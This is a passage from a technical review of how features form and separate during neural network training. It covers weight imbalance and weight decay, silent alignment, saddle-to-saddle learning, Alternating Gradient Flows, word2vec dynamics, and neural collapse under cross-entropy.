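For s = 1, this is 0.005 if d = 0.01, 0.45 if d = 1, and 0.98 if d = 10. Since D is made of squared starting weights, the directions are guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal only if those weights are small.

There is one exception. If D is a multiple of the identity, δI, then at zero loss

C^T C = W1^T (W1 W1^T − δI) W1 = (W1^T W1)² − δ W1^T W1

W1^T W1 then has the input patterns v_i as eigenvectors, so the modes have orthogonal directions however large δ is. A mode's direction has squared length √(s² + δ²/4) + δ/2, and its readout has squared length √(s² + δ²/4) − δ/2. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training equations exactly for this kind of start. They argue that standard random weights approach this condition in wide networks. However, if the hidden layer has more neurons than the inputs and outputs combined,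 D cannot have full rank, so it can't be a nonzero multiple of the identity.

### Weight decay removes the imbalance

Practitioners often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Adding (λ/2)(|W1|² + |W2|²) to the loss adds −λW1 to the first equation of motion and −λW2 to the second. The terms containing G cancel as before, which leaves

τ dD/dt = −2λD, so D(t) = D(0) e^(−2λt/τ)

If both layers have the same weight decay, every imbalance eventually disappears, whatever the starting weights. Balance then makes the modes orthogonal. But with weight decay, the network learns a mode of strength s only up to s − λ, and it drops any mode weaker than λ.

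The process is slow. With λ = 0.01 and τ = 1, an imbalance of 10 takes until time 230 to fall to 0.1. Over that period, the largest possible cosine between two modes of strength 1 falls from 0.98 to about 0.05. The network fits the task far sooner than that, so its feature directions can keep separating long after the loss has levelled off. (Weight decay also plays a part in grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples.)

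Noise in training can erode imbalance too, because the conservation law is exact only for infinitely small steps. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied networks with one output that receive a randomly perturbed target at every step. If a neuron has input weights w and output weight a, a step of size η on an example x with error r changes |w|² − a² by

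η² r² (a² |x|² − (w · x)²)

With small output weights, this is almost always negative, and the noise keeps r from settling at zero, so the input weights keep shrinking. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every neuron leaves the lazy regime this way if the network is wide enough.

### Silent alignment

A small start leads to rich training, but much of the change happens before it shows in the loss. In the variables a_i = W1 v_i (a mode's feature direction) and b_i = W2^T u_i (its readout), all products are negligible while the weights are tiny. What remains is

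τ da_i/dt = s_i b_i and τ db_i/dt = s_i a_i

The sum a_i + b_i grows exponentially and the difference a_i − b_i shrinks at the same rate, so the two vectors turn towards a common direction. If they start at right angles with the same length ε, the cosine between them is tanh(2 s_i t/τ), which reaches 0.96 at time τ/s_i, however small ε is. For a mode of strength 1 with ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, the learned strength at that time is only 0.0004, and it doesn't reach one half until about time 5.

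Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment. They showed that in a linear network with one output, alignment takes a time of about 1/s, whereas the loss starts to fall at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the initialisation scale. Reducing σ widens the gap only logarithmically. With several outputs, the weakest mode has to align before the network learns the strongest. For strengths of 4 and 1 and σ = 0.01, the weakest mode aligns at about 1 and the network learns the strongest at about 2.6, so the gap is small.

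They found the same sequence in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The tangent kernel's alignment with the labels settled at around time 50, and the loss began to fall at around time 300. Without whitening, correlations in the inputs distort the direction the first layer initially turns towards, so it has to turn again while the loss is falling. In linear networks with three or more layers, smaller starting weights slow alignment as much as they slow learning, although alignment still came first in their simulations.

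Different features don't separate during the silent phase, because repulsion between such short vectors is negligible. The angle between a_1 and a_2 once each a_i has settled into its direction therefore depends on the chance values of the starting weights. However, the network's map from inputs to outputs does become ordered. The strongest mode outgrows the others, so the input pattern the network responds to most strongly approaches v_1, even if a_1 and a_2 still overlap.

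Features in the hidden layer separate only once the repulsion terms take effect. Suppose the network has learned mode 1, and mode 2 is weaker and still small. The components of a_2 and b_2 along a_1 then shrink at the rate s_1 − s_2 (with τ = 1), while the components perpendicular to a_1 grow at the rate s_2. The ratio of the parallel components to the perpendicular ones therefore falls as e^(−s_1 t). If s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 1, a cosine of 0.6 between the two feature directions drops to about 0.01 within two units of time.

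### Silent alignment in high dimensions

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) extended this analysis to networks that learn a very large number of modes at once. The input, hidden and output dimensions grow in fixed proportion, with fewer hidden neurons than inputs, and the number of modes grows with them. The inputs are whitened. The second layer starts at zero, and the first starts with random orthogonal rows of squared length 2ρ. The imbalance is therefore 2ρ times the identity, so an exact solution exists, and random matrix theory gives its limit in high dimensions.

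They proved that training splits into two phases as ρ goes to zero. At any fixed time, the input patterns of the network's map are already aligning with those of the data, while the loss remains at its starting value. Learning happens later, at times proportional to log(1/ρ). At time c log(1/ρ), the network has completely learned every mode stronger than 1/(2c), up to the limit set by its number of hidden neurons, and has learned nothing of the weaker ones. For example, if ρ is 10⁻⁸, it learns a mode of strength 2 at about time 4.6 and a mode of strength 0.5 at about 18.4.

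With a fixed number of modes, the loss falls in steps as training passes from one saddle point to the next, but in the high-dimensional limit the steps merge into a smooth decline. High dimension also slows the alignment. With a fixed number of modes, the error in the space of the k strongest patterns shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t). In high dimensions, the gaps between neighbouring strengths can close up, which weakens the guaranteed rate to 1/t.

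How fast the network aligns with the space of all the patterns it will learn depends on the number of neurons. If there are more neurons than modes, alignment remains exponentially fast, at a rate set by the weakest mode. If there are fewer, it slows to 1/t, because the network has to separate the modes just above the cut-off from those just below. Simulations with 500 inputs closely matched these predictions.

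These theorems are about patterns in the input and output, but the formulas behind them also determine the angles in the hidden layer. During the silent phase, the overlap between the feature directions of modes i and j grows by the factor cosh(s_i t) cosh(s_j t). Their lengths grow by cosh(s_i t) and cosh(s_j t), so the cosine stays exactly at its initial value, which is typically about 0.04 with 500 inputs and 275 hidden neurons. By the end of training, the cosine is zero for every pair of modes the network has learned.

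Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to occur without whitening too, since the correlations between inputs drop out of the equations while the weights are tiny. This is consistent with Atanasov and colleagues' findings, because the early direction can be stable for a while and still be wrong at the end. It remains an open question whether the two phases still occur in high dimensions with unwhitened inputs or more layers.

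### Which layer has to be small

The overall scale is not the only thing that matters. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the case of a linear network with a single hidden neuron, f = a w · x, where the right answer is β · x. With whitened inputs, the input weights follow

dw/dt = a (β − a w)

The direction of w changes quickly when the first layer's weights are small compared with the second's. Only the part of β at right angles to w can turn w, so for a positive output weight a, the angle θ between them shrinks at the rate a |β| sin θ / |w|. If β has length 1 and θ is 60°, then a = 10 and |w| = 0.1 give a rate of 87 radians per unit of time. Swapping the two sizes gives 0.009.

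Dominé and colleagues reached the same conclusion for networks with many neurons and outputs: layers that start small take on the structure of the task, while layers that start large usually change little. But a large first layer can still change substantially. A single neuron that points the wrong way cannot fit the task by adjusting its output weight, so it has to turn, but only after a delay proportional to the imbalance. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime. With enough neurons, the network can fit the task by adjusting only the output weights, so the neurons' directions can stay the same.

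Both papers call a network lazy if its tangent kernel barely changes during training, which can be confusing. A linear network with a tiny first layer and a large second layer is lazy by this definition, because the large, nearly constant second layer dominates the kernel, even though the network's hidden directions turn completely. In a ReLU network, turning a neuron also changes which inputs activate it, so the kernel changes too. Kunin and colleagues found that ReLU networks trained to copy a teacher learned features fastest and had the lowest test error when the overall scale of the initial weights was small and the first layer was smaller than the second.

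### What each start predicts about overlap

The example of the canary and the salmon shows how much the starting weights can affect a measured angle. The two modes are what the animals share, with strength √3, and how they differ, with strength 1. Suppose the imbalance is δI and the network has fully learned both modes.

| Start | δ | Squared lengths of the mode directions | Cosine between modes | Cosine between canary and salmon |
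|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large second layer | −20 | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Balanced | 0 | 1.73 and 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Large first layer | 20 | 20.15 and 20.05 | 0 | 0.00 |

All three networks compute the same outputs. In the last row, the two animals are orthogonal because the starting weights made them so and training barely changed that. In the first row, the hidden layer exaggerates what the animals have in common, because the squared length of a mode's direction is then roughly proportional to s² instead of s.

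When both layers start with large independent random weights, even the modes are not guaranteed to be orthogonal. In the lazy regime, training barely changes the initial overlaps. For a hidden layer of m neurons, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√m, which is 0.3 for 10 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. The features of a wide, lazily trained network therefore look almost orthogonal even though repulsion has not pushed them apart. The directions of inputs that are irrelevant to the task look almost orthogonal for the same reason.

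A small cosine in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of repulsion unless someone measured it before training too. If training was rich, the cosines between modes should fall well below their starting values, and the cosines between individual inputs should come to reflect the structure of the task. Neither set of cosines should change much if training was lazy.

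## Features learned one at a time (from 2019)

If the starting weights are small enough, a network finishes learning one mode before the next has visibly begun. The loss falls in steps separated by long pauses. The pauses happen near saddle points, so researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. Each step adds something the network could not do before. This raises the question of whether learning in sequence also separates features.

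### Why training pauses

Suppose a linear network has to learn two modes, with strengths s = 3 and s = 1, and both start with a learned strength of u_0 = 10⁻⁶. With τ = 1, each mode's sigmoid curve reaches half its final height at time ln(s/u_0 − 1)/(2s). That is 2.49 for the stronger mode and 6.91 for the weaker one.

| Time | Learned strength, mode 3 | Learned strength, mode 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
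| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 5.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.0001 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 6.9 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss plateaus at 5 and again at 0.5, with a saddle point at each level. All the weights are zero at the first saddle point, and by the second the network has learned the stronger mode but the weights for the weaker one are zero. Gradient descent never changes weights that are exactly zero in both layers.

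Training never quite reaches the saddle point, because the weaker mode keeps a small part of its starting value. That part doubles every 0.35 units of time, but a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 makes no visible difference to the loss. The pause lasts until this exponential growth has made the mode large enough to affect the loss visibly.

A smaller starting value lengthens the pauses but not the steps. Whatever the starting value, the stronger mode takes 0.73 units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, and the weaker one takes 2.20. With a starting value of 0.01, the weaker mode reaches 10 per cent at time 1.20, before the stronger one reaches 90 per cent at time 1.32, so the two steps merge.

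### From the limit to finite starts

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, studied what happens as the starting strength shrinks to zero. The waiting times become infinite in this limit, so they measured time in units that grow with the wait. If the starting strength is e^(−2δ) and time is divided by δ, then as δ grows, each learned strength approaches a step function that jumps from zero to its final value at rescaled time 1/s. For strengths of 3 and 1, the jumps come at 1/3 and 1. With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the learned strengths already reach half their final values close to those times, at 0.36 and 1.00.

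Between jumps, the network computes the best fit possible for a matrix of limited rank, and that limit rises by one at each jump. Gidel and colleagues proved this for both gradient flow and training in small discrete steps, and allowed inputs that are not quite whitened. But they assumed the starting weights already line up with the modes. Silent alignment, in which small weights turn towards the modes early in training, makes that assumption more plausible for random starts.

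*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) calls learning incremental if the stronger mode is almost complete before the weaker one has changed much. If "almost complete" means 90 per cent and "not much" means 10 per cent, modes with strengths of 3 and 1 are learned incrementally from any starting value below about 0.007. For strengths of 1.1 and 1, the starting value has to be below about 4 × 10⁻²¹, which no one would use in practice.

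Depth relaxes this requirement. Gissin and colleagues studied a simplified model in which each strength σ is the N-th power of a single weight and grows at the rate

dσ/dt = σ^(2 − 2/N) (s − σ)

With N = 2, a small σ grows in proportion to its size, but with N = 3 or more, larger values also grow faster relative to their size, so a mode that is slightly ahead pulls away. Their bounds imply that for N = 3 and strengths of 1.1 and 1, an initialisation just under 10⁻⁷ is small enough for the modes to be learned in clean steps. Deeper models therefore separate modes of similar strength much more easily.

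Kunin and colleagues report that Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) described training a factorised matrix from an infinitesimal initialisation as a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the strongest mode of the current gradient to the model and then minimises the loss. In 2021, Jacot and others conjectured that linear networks of any depth move between saddle points of increasing rank in this way.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

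In 2025, Kunin and colleagues turned the idea into a general algorithm for two-layer networks, called Alternating Gradient Flows. It applies to sums of neurons trained on squared error from small initial weights, provided that the function σ in each neuron satisfies σ(0) = 0. The algorithm divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output much.

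Since neurons interact only through the residual r (target minus output), to which dormant neurons contribute almost nothing, the algorithm treats each dormant neuron as if it were alone with a fixed residual. What it gains by growing depends on its utility, the average product of its own output and the residual:

U = E[f_k(x) · r(x)]

As in silent alignment, a dormant neuron settles into a high-utility direction while its weights are still close to zero. The algorithm then runs as follows.

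1. All neurons start dormant, so the residual is the whole target.
2. Each dormant neuron turns towards a direction that maximises its utility, and the algorithm keeps a running total of the utility it has had so far.
3. The neuron whose total first reaches a threshold becomes active. The threshold depends on how small the neuron was at the start.
4. The active neurons change together until they have minimised the loss, with the dormant ones held at zero.
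5. The algorithm computes the new residual and returns to step 2. It stops when there are no dormant neurons left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

In the linear network with strengths 3 and 1, a neuron whose weights have total length one can reach a utility of at most s/2 on a mode of strength s, and its length then grows exponentially at rate s. An initial learned strength of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a length of 0.0014, and growing from there to one takes ln(1/0.0014)/s, or about 6.6/s. The strong mode therefore activates at 2.2, and the loss drops from 5 to 0.5. By then, the weak mode has grown a third of the way on a log scale, and it activates at 6.6. The sigmoid curve gives 2.5 and 6.9. The difference of about 0.3 stays the same for smaller initial strengths, so it matters less as the activation times get longer.

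For linear networks, however, Kunin and colleagues replaced neurons with a set of orthogonal basis vectors that go from dormant to active, because the freedom to rotate the hidden layer entangles the neurons. The algorithm keeps these vectors orthogonal by definition, so its success in predicting the loss curve is not independent evidence that training makes feature directions orthogonal.

### What is proved and what is matched

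The convergence proof covers diagonal linear networks, which predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, where each coefficient is the product of two trained weights. As the initial weights shrink to zero, Alternating Gradient Flows produces the same sequence of saddle points and the same jump times that Pesme and Flammarion derived for gradient flow in 2023. A learned feature can become dormant again in this model, because its coefficient can return to zero while the active coefficients adjust to a newly activated one.

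Diagonal networks are the only setting with a full proof, but each neuron in them receives only one input coordinate. The architecture therefore fixes each neuron's direction, so the proof cannot show whether training pushes directions apart.

For fully connected linear networks with correlated inputs, the predicted sequence is a conjecture, but it closely matched simulations, including some where the main axes of the inputs did not line up with the modes. The algorithm also matched the training of a simplified attention layer (the part of a language model that combines information from different words), which learned the main directions of variation in its inputs one after another.

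Kunin and colleagues also tested modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. They used a clock with 20 positions and represented each number by a shifted copy of one pattern, made of three cosine waves of different sizes. A network with 18 quadratic neurons learned the largest wave first and the smallest last. By the end, each neuron responded to a single frequency, but several neurons shared each frequency, with their peaks at different positions. According to the theory, they share because a single neuron cannot compute the sum correctly even for one frequency, while six are enough. The theory assumes that all the neurons for a frequency activate at once.

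*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extended this to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network receives a sequence of k operations and has to output their combined effect. The group's irreducible representations replace the frequencies. They express the operations as matrices that cannot be split into smaller independent blocks.

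The network learns these representations one at a time. The order depends on how strongly each appears in the encoding of the operations and on its dimension n. If all appear equally strongly, the utility of a real-valued representation is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2), where k is the number of operations. A one-dimensional representation then has 1.4 times the utility of a two-dimensional one for two operations, and 4 times for five. This bias towards low-dimensional representations had been hard to detect in earlier experiments, which used only two operations.

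The result assumes that newly active neurons stay tuned to their representation while they minimise the loss, which Marchetti and colleagues observed in experiments but did not prove in general. The separation between representations is algebraic, because different representations are orthogonal functions of the input and subtracting one from the target leaves the others intact. If the parts of the task overlapped, learning one would change what remained of the next.

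### Two reasons for a sequence

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* why a wide network can behave like a narrow one. Part of the reason is that any point where a narrow network stops learning also exists in every wider network. For example, adding a neuron with zero weights changes neither the output nor the gradients of the other neurons. Splitting a neuron into two copies that divide its output weights between them also leaves the network stuck.

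Training also preserves such arrangements. Identical neurons stay identical, and in suitable networks a neuron with zero weights stays at zero. A network that is close to one of these arrangements therefore behaves for a while as if it had fewer neurons. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | What increases from step to step |
|---|---|
| Linear network | Rank of the input-output map |
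| ReLU network | Number of kinks in the function |
| Convolutional network | Number of kernels (small filters applied across an image) |
| Self-attention | Number of attention heads |

Zhang and colleagues then identified two causes of the sequence. In linear networks, the cause is the data. Every neuron grows fastest along the strongest mode, so they all line up with it together. If the weights start at size ε, those along the next mode have grown to only about ε^(1 − s_2/s_1) by the time the strongest mode is learned. For mode strengths s_1 = 3 and s_2 = 1, and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01.

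In networks whose output is quadratic in the input weights, including the simplified attention layer, the random start causes features to be learned one at a time. A unit's growth resembles dv/dt = v², so whichever unit starts largest grows much faster than the others. Suppose two units start at 0.01 and 0.005. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller has reached only 0.0099. Under ordinary exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the smaller would have reached 0.5.

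Either cause could produce a staircase in the loss curve, but the resulting weights differ. When the data causes the sequence, the weights are low-rank and every neuron takes part in every mode. A sequence caused by the initialisation produces sparse weights, with a few large units and the rest near zero, and only this pattern resembles specialisation.

The simulations supported the distinction. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau from the linear network except the one at the start, but the attention layer kept its plateaus. Adding units had little effect on the linear network but shortened the attention layer's plateaus, because more random draws leave smaller gaps between the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues also found a staircase with large starting weights if these were close to low rank, so a small start is not strictly necessary.

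The mechanism fails in a tanh network. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons line up as in a linear network while the weights are small. Once the weights grow, training no longer preserves that arrangement, and nothing drives the network towards the next saddle point. The theorems about growth cover two-layer networks near the starting point, and the argument that the process repeats is partly heuristic.

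### Deeper networks

Theorists have so far mainly analysed how deep ReLU networks escape from the starting point. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that in the direction along which tiny weights grow fastest, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the singular values other than the largest account for at most a constant times 1/√ℓ of the sum of squared singular values. The ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers, because the values that reach it are mostly positive already.

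However, the first thing a deep network learns need not correspond to a single direction in its first layer. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a task with eight points evenly spaced on a circle and targets that alternate between 1 and −1. If every layer of a three-layer network has rank one, the weights can escape at a speed of at most 0.414. With a rank-two first layer of four neurons, they can reach 0.5, and in experiments wider networks found this faster route more often.

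They also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits. One singular value dominated each layer after the first escape, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second one emerged late in training. This fits a sequence of increasing rank, but the theory doesn't extend past the first escape.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied saddle points encountered later in training, where some neurons have zero weights. They proved that if training comes close enough to such a point, it stays near it for a long time, while the small weights stay small and settle into fixed directions, much as they do near the origin. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle point of the same kind. Whether deep networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training remains an open problem.

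### Word vectors from real text

Evidence from real text comes from word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector, so that words that often appear near each other get large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss until they could solve the training equations. They approximated the loss near zero, used one vector per word instead of two, and gave every pair of words the same total weight. The loss then becomes, up to constants,

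L = ¼ ||W W^T − M||²

where the rows of W are the word vectors. This is the earlier single-matrix model of repulsion with a new target M, whose entries compare how often two words occur together, P_ij, with what chance would predict, P_i P_j:

M_ij = 2 (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

Words that co-occur three times as often as chance have an entry of 1 in M, and words that never co-occur have an entry of −2. When the weights start very small, the model learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, strongest first, until it runs out of dimensions. Each follows the sigmoid curve. The derivation for random starting weights is not fully rigorous.

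Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model and word2vec on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The predicted growth curves fitted the simplified model closely, even though its starting weights were not small. The strongest features corresponded to topics. The words closest to the first three were personal names, terms of government and terms of geography. By the hundredth feature, the closest words no longer had an obvious theme. On a standard test of analogies, the simplified model got 65.1 per cent right and word2vec 68.0 per cent.

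This is good evidence that sequential learning occurs on natural data, but weaker evidence about separation. The features are the principal components of the word vectors, which are orthogonal by definition, whatever the training did. Their match with the eigenvectors of M is more informative, because the theory calculates those eigenvectors from the text alone. In word2vec itself, the match is looser and the components mix slightly during training.

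The concepts people care about also don't always match single components. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between paired words, such as "went" and "going", was spread over a handful of strong components and many weak ones. As training added components, this difference first became clearer and then noisier.

### New but not orthogonal

The residual explains why each feature is new. Once the active neurons have minimised the squared error, no change in their output weights can lower it further, so the residual is uncorrelated with the response of every active neuron:

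E[r(x) σ(w_k · x)] = 0

A dormant neuron therefore has zero utility if its input weights equal those of an active neuron or, when σ is the ReLU, are a positive multiple of them, so the next neuron to activate has to respond to something else. This argument works for any σ and doesn't require enough dimensions for all the features, but it assumes that learned features drop out of the loss and that the active neurons have finished adjusting.

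However, "something else" can still overlap with what the network has already learned. Suppose a diagonal linear network has the target y = 3x_1 + x_2, where both inputs have variance one and their correlation is 0.5. The correlation of y with x_1 is 3.5 and with x_2 it is 2.5, so the network learns x_1 first and gives it a coefficient of 3.5. The residual is then x_2 − 0.5x_1, which is uncorrelated with x_1, as the argument requires. But the network has no neuron for this residual, so it activates the neuron for x_2 instead. Because x_2 is still correlated with x_1, the coefficient of x_1 falls back to 3 as the network learns x_2.

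Two equally strong modes grow together and can still be orthogonal, so orthogonal modes need not be learned one at a time. The order of learning can also depend on how the loss weights the examples. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that reweighting the loss in a squared-error model of next-word prediction made the network learn all the modes at the same time.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) give a nonlinear example in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. They approximate the early training of each layer by a calculation that selects eigenvectors of a single matrix of correlations with the label. The selected features are orthogonal because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. Within a layer, the network doesn't have to subtract one feature before it can learn another. The neurons end up as random mixtures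 of these features, so here too the features are orthogonal without individual neurons specialising in them.

Learning in sequence can even push features together for a time. During the plateau when a network has learned only what the canary and the salmon have in common, the two animals have nearly the same hidden vector, with a cosine close to 1. The cosine falls to 0.27 only when the network learns how they differ. Whether training seems to have merged the two animals or pulled them apart therefore depends on whether you measure the overlap on the plateau or at the end.

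## How the loss changes the arrangement of directions (from 2020)

Nearly all the theory so far uses squared error. In a linear network, the repulsion between features is the gradient of squared interference, so a different loss produces a different repulsion and possibly different angles. A correlation loss produces no repulsion because it has no term for the interaction between neurons. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which keeps pushing features apart past a right angle.

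### What squaring does to overlaps

Squaring penalises one large overlap more than several small ones with the same total. A single overlap of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.16, while four overlaps of 0.1 give 0.01 each, or 0.04 together. A penalty on the absolute value would be 0.4 in both cases. Squaring also affects the path of training. The derivative of x² is 2x, so gradient descent pushes four times as hard on an overlap of 0.4 as on one of 0.1, whereas with an absolute-value penalty it would push equally hard on both.

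But this comparison keeps the sum of the overlaps fixed, and geometry doesn't. What it limits is the sum of their squares. For four directions of length one in a plane, the lower bound on that sum is 4, and very different arrangements reach it:

| Four directions in a plane | Sum of squared overlaps | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, 90° apart | 4 | 4 |
| At 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 4 | 2 |
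| At 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 4 | 4 |

All three are minima of the squared penalty, even though the first merges features completely. Of the three, the second has the lowest fourth-power penalty because it spreads the overlap over more pairs. Both penalties are the same for overlaps of −1 and 1, although a ReLU at the output can cancel negative interference.

### Cross-entropy pushes past the right angle

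A classifier with K classes gives each class j a vector w_j and scores it by z_j = w_j · h, where h is the last hidden vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Cross-entropy is −log p_k, where k is the correct class. For a single example, gradient flow gives

dw_k/dt = (1 − p_k) h and dw_j/dt = −p_j h for every other class j

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) describes the same pattern in language models, where the classes are tokens. The correct token's vector moves towards h, and all the others move in the opposite direction.

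With squared error, the vector w_j of a wrong class would move at −(w_j · h) h, which is zero once w_j is at right angles to h. The cross-entropy term is never zero, because p_j is always positive. Suppose three classes have scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the first is correct. Lowering the two wrong scores to −1 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.24 to 0.09, but would increase the squared error if the target for wrong classes were 0.

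However, softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the same loss as 2, −1 and −1. Class vectors at right angles can therefore achieve the same loss as vectors at obtuse angles if they are longer. If w_k equals h for each class, a lead of 3 over the other classes requires a squared length of 3 at right angles but only 2 at 120°, so weight decay favours the wider angle.

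### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied what happens when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training examples, and called the result neural collapse. The last hidden vectors of all examples in a class converge to the class average. Once the overall average is subtracted, the class averages have equal lengths, and the angles between them are equal and as large as possible. They form a simplex, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Each w_k lines up with its class average, and the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the example's last hidden vector.

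To explain this, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, ignored the earlier layers and treated the last hidden vector of each example as a free parameter to be trained. The scores are then a product W H of two trained matrices, so this is a factorised model. It is also a two-layer linear network whose inputs are one-hot vectors, with a single 1 marking the example.

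Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved that with weight decay on both matrices, equally many examples per class and at least K dimensions, every global minimum is a simplex. A short argument shows why. Take one example per class, with hidden vector h_k, and call (w_k − w_j) · h_k the margin of class k over class j. The loss for class k is

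log(1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^(−margin over j))

This function is convex, so for a given average margin the total loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. The average margin works out as Σ_k (w_k − w̄) · h_k / (K − 1), where w̄ is the mean of the class vectors. For a given sum of squared lengths, this is largest when w̄ is zero and each h_k points along w_k. Equal margins then force the class vectors to have equal lengths r and equal angles θ. Since they sum to zero,

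0 = |w_1 + … + w_K|² = K r² + K(K − 1) r² cos θ

and so cos θ = −1/(K − 1). For K = 3 the cosine is −0.5 and the angle 120°. For K = 10 it is −0.11, or 96°, and for K = 1,000 the angle exceeds 90° by only 0.06°. No K directions can all be further apart than this, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative.

Subtracting the mean from K orthogonal vectors of equal length leaves a simplex. This also explains why two results for squared error appear to conflict. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, note that squared error makes the class averages orthogonal, but *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) derives a simplex in a model with a free bias (a trained constant added to each score). The vectors form a simplex when the model can drop their common component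 without increasing the loss, and a free bias allows this by supplying the part of the scores common to all examples.

These results describe minima, but Zhu and colleagues also proved that, with more than K dimensions, every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point with a downhill direction, so training from a random start almost surely ends at a simplex. In their experiments, three quite different optimisers produced neural collapse in an image classifier. Collapse persisted when they assigned the labels at random, so the final arrangement need not reflect any resemblance between the inputs.

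### The path to a simplex

Without weight decay, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite weights, because lengthening the vectors always lowers the loss of a correct classifier. Whether the directions converge to a simplex therefore depends on the path the weights take during training. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, gave the first proof that the directions converge to a simplex under gradient flow on this model. The proof applies when the number of classes is a power of two and the starting weights already line up with a particular set of modes.

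With four classes, say cat, dog, car and truck, these modes are the three ways of splitting the classes into two pairs. One mode separates the animals from the vehicles. Let a_1, a_2 and a_3 be the strengths the network has learned, in suitable units. The relative growth rate of the third is

(da_3/dt)/a_3 = 2(e^(−2(a_1 + a_3)) + e^(−2(a_2 + a_3))) / D

where D is 1 + e^(−2(a_1 + a_2)) + e^(−2(a_1 + a_3)) + e^(−2(a_2 + a_3)). While all three are tiny, each grows at rate 1, independently of the others, as with squared error. But if a_1 and a_2 have reached 3 while a_3 is still 0.01, the third grows at a rate of only 0.01. Two splits are enough to tell four classes apart, so little loss remains to drive the third.

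Until a_3 catches up, the class vectors form a square in a plane instead of a tetrahedron, so some pairs are at right angles and others point in opposite directions. With squared error, the third mode would keep growing independently of the others.

With eight or more classes, the network can move further away from the simplex before approaching it. This usually doesn't happen when the starting weights are small and random. Garrod and colleagues showed that in a wide network, the scores approach the simplex pattern while the weights are still tiny, much as in silent alignment.

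### More classes than dimensions

A simplex of K directions needs K − 1 dimensions. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, and face-recognition systems have far more people than dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied the minima in this case. They fixed all vectors at length one and divided the scores by a temperature τ, which they let shrink towards zero.

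At low temperature, only the smallest margin matters. A margin m contributes e^(−m/τ) to the sum inside the logarithm, so margins of 0.5 and 1 contribute 0.61 and 0.37 when τ = 1, but 0.0067 and 0.00005 when τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the class vectors maximise the smallest distance between any one vector and the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

- In a plane, the vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. With five classes, neighbours have a cosine of 0.31.
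- With at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions, they form a simplex.
- With between d + 2 and 2d classes, the vectors can lie along the positive and negative coordinate axes, so every overlap is 0 or −1.

With more than 2d classes, some pairs of class vectors must be at acute angles, and the loss affects how the overlap is distributed. Cross-entropy also breaks the tie between the three arrangements of four directions in a plane. At τ = 1, if each class's hidden vector equals its class vector, the average losses are 1.01 for two identical pairs, 0.94 for the 45° spacing and 0.63 for the square.

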